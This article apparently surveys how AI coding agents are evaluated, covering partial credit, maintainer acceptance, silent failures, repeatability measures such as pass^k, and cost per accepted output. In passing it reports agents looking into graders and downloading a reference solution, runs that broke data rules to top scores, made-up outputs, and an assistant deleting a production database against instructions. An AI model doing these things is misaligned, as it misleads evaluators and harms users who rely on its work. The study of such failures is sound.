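GPT-6 Astra leads on both measures, but 21 of its 47 games miss at least one requirement. Opus 5 and Sol rank in opposite order on the two measures. Opus 5 failed nine of the 102 most basic browser checks, such as whether the game starts, while Sol failed none. A game that doesn't start also fails most other checks, so Opus 5's failures were probably concentrated in fewer games. But each model wrote each game only once, so a difference of three games could easily be chance.

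The only check an output fails can be the most important one. Astra's version of a restaurant game, *Diner Dasher*, passed the source checks and the most basic browser checks, but dragging with the mouse or a finger had no effect, so the player couldn't serve any customers.

Checks that only inspect the code are especially easy to pass. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 98% to 99% of these checks on average, whether or not it could run its game. But its strict successes rose from 9 to 18 when it had a full set of tools instead of only file access and a syntax checker.

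Usable work can also grow more slowly than finished work. When the same model's limit rose from 30 to 120 turns, the number of games that reached the grader rose from 10 to 47, but the number of strict successes, meaning games that met every requirement, rose only from 7 to 18.

The gap is wider in *FrontierChallenge*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex had the highest average score, 87.9 out of 100, but completed only 20 of 97 tasks (20.6%). Its 77 incomplete submissions still averaged about 85. On the six electrochemistry tasks, the best average was 94.9, but no agent completed any of them.

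Some complete work may have failed because of the grading. A language model judges part of each submission three times, and the average score must be at least 99.9 to pass. If the judge wrongly withholds a two-point item in one reading, the score drops to 99.3 and the task counts as incomplete. The judge found faults in at least 85% of incomplete submissions in the three fields with the lowest pass rates, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry, where the best agent completed 60% of tasks. The difference could arise because the work in those three fields was worse, the judge was stricter, or the judge assessed more of the work.

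### When partial credit is fair

Partial credit makes sense if a user can benefit from the finished parts or easily add the missing ones. In one FrontierChallenge task, the agent must measure wound healing from 18 microscope images and submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report. If a plot lacks a label, the user can fix it in a minute, and a score of 95 would be fair. But if the script compares the wrong images, the tables, plots and conclusions are wrong, even though every file is there.

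One way to put a number on this is to ask how much work the output saves:

$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{\text{time to check and repair the output}}{\text{time to do the job from scratch}} .$$

METR's 2025 *Research Update* gives rough figures for this formula. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found that none could be merged without changes. Each had at least three of five kinds of problem, such as missing tests or documentation. Four had passed the original tests, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix those. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so the four patches would earn a credit of about two thirds, compared with zero under strict success.

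These numbers are only illustrative, because they cover just four patches and the estimates don't come from the projects' maintainers. They also hold only if the reviewer finds every fault. The credit can even be negative if checking and repairing the output takes longer than starting over.

A compromise is to require the essential parts and give partial credit only for the rest. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) do this for pull requests in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for qualities such as readable code.

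The result then depends on what counts as a blocker. One task required a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. That matters to a maintainer who will work on the code for years, but not to someone who needs the program only once.

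### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR's March 2026 study tested whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 such patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

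The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the share of patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for this variation.

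The adjustment is uncertain because the human rate of 68% is based on 47 patches. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 54% to 80%, but METR calculates its intervals as if 68% were exact. For the model with a rate of 34%, the adjusted rate could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

Some rejected patches broke other code or had bugs that the tests had missed, and others were merely hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. Even when METR counted every patch that the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable, the models scored only about half as high as they did when graded by the tests.

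METR also estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes if passing the tests was enough and 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept the patch. METR considers it well established that the difference is large, but not that it is growing.

METR leaves open the possibility that the models can write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers lacked the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognized the human patches. In the models' favor, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

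The closest evidence on newer models comes from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the October version of the benchmark with blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. Since a solution that violates a blocker scores zero and no solution can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have met every blocker. These scores aren't comparable with METR's, because the tasks are larger and a language model applies some of the criteria. But they suggest that the best models still often write code that a maintainer would send back.

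Stricter standards and larger tasks also separate models that look similar on easier tests. On version 1.1, the six models that Cognition compares scored between 47.0% and 54.6%. On version 2.0, the two leaders lost about 10 points each and the other four lost 19 to 26.

### Problems that remain after a merge

A patch can be merged and still need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks later fixes to 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents. The odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high as for human pull requests in the same projects. For example, if 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The changes that later needed a fix looked much like the others when they were merged, so reviewers had few signs of a problem.

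Maintainers may also accept a claim that nobody has checked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agent-written changes meant to make programs faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change did anything.

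Coding agents often write weak tests. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) analyzed 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained only weak checks or no explicit check of the result. Such a test may pass even when the result is wrong. Lu and colleagues guard against this by running the agent's tests on the original, faulty code and requiring them to fail.

A merge can also give the agent too much credit, because reviewers may have told it what to change or finished the work themselves. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 pull requests by agents and concluded that the outcome alone isn't enough to judge an agent. Some rejections had more to do with how the project was run than with the agent's work.

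### The cost of a silent failure

If an agent delivers no file, a program can detect this and rerun the agent, or the user can do the job by hand. If it delivers a plausible but wrong file, people may build on it before anyone notices. In Advani's customer-service examples, the customer believes the refund is on its way and stops asking. The shortcut runs in NatureBench, some of which had made-up output, would also have looked finished without a judge to catch them.

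Mehta's results show how much this matters when choosing a model. Out of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaves 3 without a patch and 32 with a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves 30 without a patch and 20 with a wrong one, and all 56 of GPT-5's failures are wrong patches. Suppose a missing patch costs the user one unit and an undetected wrong patch costs $k$ units. The total costs per 100 runs are then:

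| Cost of a wrong patch ($k$) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 50 | 56 |
| 2 | 67 | 70 | 112 |
| 5 | 163 | 130 | 280 |
| 10 | 323 | 230 | 560 |

Claude is the best choice as long as a wrong patch is less than 2.25 times as bad as a missing one. Above that ratio, Gemini is better, although it fixes fewer bugs and has the lowest submit rate of the four models.

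Many of Gemini's runs with no patch look more like an agent that got stuck than like honest abstentions, which is how Mehta describes them. On the five tasks where Gemini never submitted anything, it kept repeating the same commands, usually until close to the 250-step limit. The user still benefits, because a stuck agent is easy to notice.

A user who reviews every patch can avoid most of the harm from silent failures, but has to spend time on the good patches too. To find one that works, the user would have to review 1.4 patches from Gemini on average, 1.5 from Claude, 2.3 from GPT-5 and 5.5 from Llama 4. Reviewing that many Llama 4 patches may take longer than fixing the bug by hand.

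Users could save time by reviewing only suspicious runs, if they could identify them. Mehta found that tasks with silent failures tended to have shorter runs, perhaps because the agent settled on a wrong explanation early. But the correlation was only −0.26, so run length explains about 7% of the variation. Run length may help a reviewer decide which patches to check first, but it is too weak a signal to justify skipping the review of a long run.

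## How often success repeats when the same task is run again

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same files, instructions and settings. How often this happens varies greatly. In Mehta's tests, each model produced either five working patches or none for nearly every task. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third.

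Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. When $k = 1$, both equal the single-run success rate, usually written pass@1. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises or stays the same, while pass^k falls or stays the same.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Running an agent exactly $k$ times on a task gives only a yes or a no for each measure. A better estimate comes from running it $n$ times, with $n$ larger than $k$, and checking every possible group of $k$ runs. If $c$ of the $n$ runs succeed, the estimates for that task are

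$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs. Suppose three of four runs succeed and $k = 2$. There are six possible pairs of runs. Three of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. No pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1.

The simpler method of raising the success rate $c/n$ to the power $k$ overestimates pass^k on average. For example, if a task succeeds half the time, its true pass^2 is 0.25. With two runs, the formula above gives 1 when both succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. The simpler method differs only when exactly one run succeeds, where it gives 0.25 instead of 0, and this raises its average to 0.375.

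Both measures have to be calculated for each task and then averaged over all tasks in the benchmark. The next table shows why, using three invented agents that each succeed in 70% of their runs.

| Success probability in each run | Single-run average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every task | 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| 1 on half of the tasks, 0.4 on the other half | 0.7 | 0.961 | 0.505 |
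| 1 on 70% of the tasks, 0 on the others | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

In the first row, pass^5 is $0.7^5 = 0.168$ and pass@5 is $1 - 0.3^5 = 0.998$. In the second, the easy tasks score 1 on both measures, and the hard ones score $0.4^5 = 0.010$ on pass^5 and $1 - 0.6^5 = 0.922$ on pass@5. Averaging the two halves gives a pass^5 of 0.505 and a pass@5 of 0.961. Averaging the success rates over tasks before taking the fifth power would give 0.168 for all three agents.

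If an agent's average success rate is $\bar p$, its pass^k must lie between $\bar p^{\,k}$ and $\bar p$. At an average of 99%, pass^5 can only be between 95% and 99%, so measuring it adds little. At 70%, it can be anywhere from 17% to 70%.

### Ten runs of the same benchmark

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times on each of twelve setups, for a total of 60,000 runs. The setups combined three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The table compares two setups' scores with what they would have been if every task had been equally hard for that setup.

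| | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Agents' results are far more repeatable than they would be if all tasks were equally hard, because agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. But they solve many other tasks in only some runs. The share of tasks with mixed results over five runs is pass@5 minus pass^5, which is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2. If DeepSWE-preview solves a task on its first run, the chance that it also succeeds on the next four is 45% (its pass^5 of 15.5% divided by its pass@1 of 34.4%). For Devstral-2, the chance is 77%.

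Repeatability also depends on the harness. With the R2E-Gym harness and a temperature of 0, Devstral-2 solved an average of 35.4% of tasks per run, and about 60% of tasks at least once in five runs.

Even at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, its output can vary between runs because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which token ranks as most likely. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation between runs, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

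A small difference early in a run can determine whether it succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at a temperature of 0, had to make the Paginator class in the web framework Django iterable. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, after which the model planned to search for the class in one run and to check Django's source code in the other. In the first run, it searched only the file it planned to edit and inserted the new code where it broke Python's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and solved the task.

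### Why a stable average can hide unstable tasks

An agent's benchmark score can stay nearly the same from run to run even when the set of tasks it solves changes a great deal, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. In 2024, six runs of *SWE-agent* on 300 tasks scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once across the six runs.

If results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

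$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p_t(1-p_t)}}{N}},$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's success probability on task $t$, the bar denotes the mean over tasks, and $N$ is the number of tasks. With 500 tasks, the first invented agent above has a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points and the second 1.5 points. These are small numbers, although the first agent's result on any given task is quite unpredictable.

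They are still large enough to matter when two agents are close. In the twelve setups, standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The usual approximation for the number of runs each agent needs is

$$\text{runs} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference between the agents. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

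### Repeated attempts at short programming problems

The gap between average success and repeatable success differs between models, even on short problems. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models five times each on 100 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The models wrote each solution in a single reply, without tools, so the results are about models rather than agents.

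With the longer of two prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of its attempts and Qwen-Turbo passed 34.4%. Gemini solved 36% of the problems on all five attempts and Qwen-Turbo solved 32%, so Gemini's lead shrank from 19 points to four by this measure. Qwen-Turbo wasn't good at these problems, but it almost always got the same result on all five attempts at a given problem.

Some models also ranked differently depending on the measure. With the shorter prompt, o4-mini had a higher average pass rate than DeepSeek-R1 (85.6% to 84.4%) but a smaller share of problems that it solved every time (69% to 75%). That difference of six problems could be chance. It is more certain that scores tend to drop the most for models with middling success rates when every attempt has to succeed, because their results can vary the most between attempts.

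### The Princeton reliability metrics

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics for how dependable an agent is, apart from how often it succeeds. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. From GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that involve browsing the web and reading files, they used the 165-question validation set. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used only the 26 airline tasks whose answers had passed an independent check. Neither benchmark involves fixing code in a software repository, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

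The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If a share $s$ of the runs at a task succeed, the task's score is

$$(2s - 1)^2,$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four runs agree and 0.04 if three do. An agent that fails every run therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so this score has to be read alongside the success rate.

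Running a task only five times also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail, so the average score is 0.2. With three runs, the average would be 0.33. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

The first version of the paper used a formula that mistakenly gave 0 to every task whose runs didn't all succeed or all fail. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the formula has since been corrected. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reports consistency scores of 30% to 75%. With the corrected formula, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores from 55% to 87%.

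Overall reliability is the average of three groups of metrics:

- Consistency covers outcomes, the actions an agent takes, and the resources it uses.
- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Robustness is how well its success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.

Accuracy rose much more than overall reliability over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

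The comparison between accuracy and overall reliability depends partly on their scales. In the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. All 15 agents already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85, presumably because it fails so consistently. Some of the slow progress in reliability is therefore due to how the metrics work. The individual scores are more informative than the total, and they show that even the most accurate agents have many tasks that they complete on some runs and fail on others.

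As of late November 2026, the newest models in the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Its latest results come after a repair to the GAIA test setup, which had let agents find the answers in a file or on websites that hosted copies.

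### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Consistency needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail the same tasks each time. If an agent always fails the same tasks, users can learn to avoid them, which is harder when the failures change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with perfect accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

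At 80%, the tracker's highest accuracy, an agent's chance of five successes in a row (pass^5) could be anywhere from 33% to 80%, so accuracy is a poor guide to repeatability. At 99% accuracy, most of that uncertainty is gone. However, Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm, for example, wants different ideas each time. But users can ignore or reweight the metrics that don't suit their purpose. This seems right for coding too, since a developer may not care whether an agent edits files in the same order every time, but does care whether the fix works every time.

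The choice of metrics is also partly subjective. Rabanser and colleagues chose theirs before running the experiments so that they wouldn't pick ones that favored their hypothesis.

They also consider that reliability may be improving fast, though more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their first set of results continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability within three years. They doubt this because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the previous one. That is a reasonable guess, but their data can't confirm it.

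### Longer tasks

An agent can look more dependable on a benchmark of short tasks than it will be on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need, and ran each task three times. The last two columns show the average partial-credit score, from 0 to 1.

| Time a person needs | Full success, all tasks | Partial credit, software engineering | Partial credit, document processing |
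|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Software tasks got much harder as they got longer, but length made little difference to document tasks. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, while a software task of that length needs 15 to 25. Difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the number of steps than on the time a person would take.

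The ranking of the models also changes with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but came fourth on the longest (66.7%). Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were nearly equal on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but about 20 points apart on the longest, at 34.3% and 54.5%.

Khanal and colleagues call their ordering of models on the longest tasks a reliability ranking, but it is based on single-run success rather than pass^k. It therefore shows which models succeed most often on long tasks, but not which ones repeat their successes when the same task is run again.

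Their measure of how much variance grows with task length has a similar problem. It divides the variance in success rates across tasks in the two longer groups by the variance in the two shorter groups. For MiniMax M2.5, the ratio is 2.60, which they interpret as a sign of capability. But the variance of pass-or-fail results depends on the average, and is largest when the average is near 50%. MiniMax M2.5's average fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones. If the model had always passed or always failed each task, that fall alone would give a ratio of $(0.832 \times 0.168)/(0.939 \times 0.061) \approx 2.4$, so the measure adds little to the averages.

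In a trial run for the same study, survivorship bias accidentally inflated three models' success rates by up to 15%. The models ran on free accounts and used up their daily allowance after the short tasks but before the long ones, so the harder runs were missing from the results.

### InfraBench: partial, repeated and occasional success

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 12 system administration tasks, such as recovering a damaged database or setting up distributed storage. Each combination attempted each task three times, starting from a fresh copy of the system each time.

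Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code had the highest mean score, 89.2%, which includes partial credit. It completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%), also the highest rate, and completed 10 of the 12 tasks perfectly at least once. (The benchmark calls the share of perfect attempts "Pass@1", but the 1 stands for a perfect score, not for one attempt. Its "Pass@0.5" is the share of attempts that earned at least half the points.)

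Gao and colleagues don't report how many tasks each agent completed perfectly all three times, but their counts limit the possible answers. Fable 5's 28 perfect attempts were all on 10 tasks, which it attempted 30 times in total. The other two attempts were on either one task or two, so it completed 8 or 9 tasks perfectly every time. The last column below gives the same calculation for three other agents.

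| Agent | Perfect attempts, of 36 | Tasks perfect at least once, of 12 | Tasks perfect all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Claude Code | 28 | 10 | 8 or 9 |
| Grok 4.5, Cursor CLI | 27 | 10 | 7 or 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini CLI | 23 | 8 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Qoder CLI | 20 | 9 | 2 to 5 |

Fable 5 was much more repeatable than expected from its 77.8% success rate. It completed at least 67% of tasks three times in a row, compared with about 47% if every attempt at every task had a 77.8% chance of success. Most of its imperfect attempts came from two tasks that it never completed.

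Kimi K2.7 Code completed 9 of the 12 tasks at least once, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 8. But Kimi completed at most 5 tasks every time, compared with 7 for Gemini. A user who can check the results and try again might prefer Kimi, while one who needs the work done right the first time would prefer Gemini. With only 12 tasks, however, neither ranking is certain.

Many attempts fell short of perfect because the agent repaired the system but didn't clean up afterward. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked but 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, though only two tasks had cleanup checks. One of those tasks came from a real incident at a university computing center and also required the agent to mark the incident as closed. Of the 54 attempts by all the agents, only one did this, and it was by Grok 4.5.

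### When the best run is the one that broke the rules

Reporting the best of several runs favors whoever made the most attempts. It can also select a run that got its high score by breaking the rules. Gao and colleagues had a language model review the recorded commands from InfraBench. Of the 27 suspicious commands, 22 involved looking into the grading system, and one agent downloaded the published reference solution twice.

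*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how such runs affect the choice of the best one. Agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers scored the final program on a million flights hidden from the agents. The score is the chance that the program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original program scored 0.7148. Three agents were each run with two models, with 52 attempts per combination and 312 in all.

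Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules for using the data. Five trained on a file that the agents were allowed to use only for testing, and the other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict. The study's seven highest scores all came from these runs. Without them, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

None of these runs had access to the hidden flights. The runs that trained on the test file may have predicted better because they had extra data from the same year as the hidden flights. But a user who had ruled out that data for a good reason couldn't use the result. A program that relies on the whole batch has a more practical flaw, since its prediction for one flight can depend on the other flights in the file.

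Only 3% of runs broke the rules, and excluding them hardly changes the comparison between average scores. Those runs matter much more to a team that picks the highest score. If a team drew three of the 312 runs at random and kept the best, it would select one of the top seven about 7% of the time. This rises to 20% with ten runs and about 70% with fifty, so a team that makes more attempts has more reason to check its best run.

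Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka searched every final program for both violations and read each program the search flagged. As simpler safeguards, they suggest letting agents see scores on the test file but not its answers, and testing whether a prediction changes when the rest of the batch does.

With rule-breaking runs excluded, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. The gain from ten attempts is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest average scores among the six combinations. An agent with ten attempts could therefore beat a better agent with one, so a fair comparison has to give both the same number of attempts.

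Even then, a few attempts are weak evidence of which agent is better. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents using the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent had the higher average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. By the formula above, they would need 39 to 113 runs per agent to tell apart the most different agents on the two GLM models they tested. In a separate experiment, switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, but the smaller model still won 28% of single-run comparisons.

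The programs' gains over the original also shrank by about two-thirds on new data from the following year's flights.

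## Which measure suits which decision

An agent that often delivers nothing can still be a good choice if its user notices the failures and can run it again. Suppose agent A finishes half of its runs and averages 0.9 on those it finishes, while agent B finishes 95% and averages 0.7. With one attempt per task, A's expected score is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and B's is $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$.

Now suppose the user reruns each failed task until there is a valid output or the $n$ allowed attempts run out. If the attempts are independent, the delivered score becomes

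$$S_n = S_{\text{finished}}\,\bigl[1-(1-\bar c)^n\bigr].$$

B still leads by 0.698 to 0.675 with two attempts, but A leads by 0.788 to 0.700 with three. Each agent's score approaches its conditional score as the number of attempts $n$ grows, so the conditional score is the right measure for someone who can retry as often as necessary at no cost.

This calculation treats the score as a grade, such as the share of human competitors that a submission beats. If 0.9 instead means that 90% of finished outputs are correct, a user who can recognize a wrong output would rerun the task after a wrong output as well as after a missing one. B is then more likely than A to produce at least one correct result for any number of attempts (96% against 83% with three). For pass-or-fail work, retries therefore favor A only if the user can tell when an output is missing but not when it is wrong.

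### What weakens the case for retries

Reruns cost money, and with up to three attempts per task, A needs 1.75 runs on average and B needs 1.05. Suppose a perfect result is worth $10 and the value falls in proportion to the score. If a run costs $1, A earns $6.13 per task after costs and B earns $5.95. At $3 per run, A earns $2.63 and B earns $3.84. A earns more only when a run costs less than about an eighth of what a perfect result is worth.

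The user also has to notice each failure. If a file has a wrong column and nobody checks it, the user stops trying and is left with a worthless result. The table's fourth column assumes that one in five of A's failed runs looks finished. A then barely leads with three attempts, and falls behind if the share rises to 21%.

Recurring failures do the most damage. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If A's completion rate follows the same pattern as these success figures, with an even chance on the mixed third, A still finishes half of its runs.

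| Attempts allowed | B | A, independent failures | A, one failure in five unnoticed | A, a third of tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.698 | 0.675 | 0.630 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.788 | 0.702 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.750 | 0.600 |

In the last column, A never catches up with B, even with unlimited free retries. A buyer can check for this problem by rerunning a sample of failed tasks once. If A's failures were independent, half of the reruns would finish the task. Under the GPT-5 pattern, only one in six would.

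### Cost per accepted output

For work that somebody reviews, the user can combine most of these considerations by dividing the whole bill by the number of outputs the reviewer accepts. If a run costs $r$, reviewing an output costs $v$, and an accepted output scores one and everything else zero, then

$$\text{cost per accepted output} = \frac{r}{S_{\text{all}}} + \frac{v}{S_{\text{finished}}}.$$

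The delivered score determines how many runs the user pays for, and the conditional score determines how many outputs someone must review. If a run costs $2 and a review costs $15 of an engineer's time, each accepted output from A costs $4.44 in runs and $16.67 in reviews, or $21.11 in total. Each accepted output from B costs $3.01 in runs and $21.43 in reviews, or $24.44 in total. A is cheaper whenever a review costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a run. Time spent repairing outputs or doing tasks the agent gave up on adds to these costs.

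### Three uses

| Use | Measure to compare first | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant whose work a person checks | Conditional score, by the reviewer's own standard | The cost of runs that deliver nothing |
| An unattended pipeline | Delivered score, and pass^k if the same task recurs | How much harm a wrong output does |
| A search for one excellent result | pass@k, with $k$ set by the budget | Whether anyone can tell which result is best |

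When a coding assistant produces no patch, the user notices at once and usually loses little more than the price of the run and some waiting time. A bad patch takes up a reviewer's time, so the share of finished patches that are good matters more than the share of runs that produce a patch. Users should judge patches by their own standard, since an agent that tops a benchmark may still fall short of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

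Reviewers could save time if the agent indicated which outputs to distrust. Discrimination is the measure to use for this, rather than calibration. Rabanser and colleagues measure both. Calibration compares an agent's stated confidence with its success rate, and discrimination is the chance that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure. An agent that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reviewer choose what to check.

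In an unattended pipeline, nobody can recover a lost run, so the measure has to include every run. If the pipeline checks files and retries automatically, the buyer should measure the delivered score with those retries included. When the same job has to work every time, pass^k is the better measure. If an agent succeeds on 99% of its runs of a nightly job, and the runs are independent, it has only a 74% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure.

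The delivered score normally counts a wrong output as zero, the same as a missing one. If A's 0.9 and B's 0.7 are shares of correct outputs, then with one attempt at each of 100 tasks, A leaves 50 tasks unfinished and gets 5 wrong, while B leaves 5 unfinished and gets 28 or 29 wrong. If the harm from a wrong output is at least 0.92 times the benefit of a correct one, A is the better choice even without retries.

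Rare disasters need a separate limit. Rabanser and colleagues define a safety score as one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation (severity 1) on 1% of tasks. A severe violation might be deleting a production database, which they report a Replit AI assistant did despite instructions forbidding it. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide such cases, and they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

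In a search, one success can make up for many failures. Someone looking for a faster algorithm can discard 99 broken programs if the hundredth is excellent and a test can confirm it. The comparison should therefore give each agent the same budget, not the same number of attempts. Suppose a run of agent X costs $5 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a run of agent Y costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time. For $5, X has a 30% chance of success and Y has a 41% chance, if Y's five attempts are independent.

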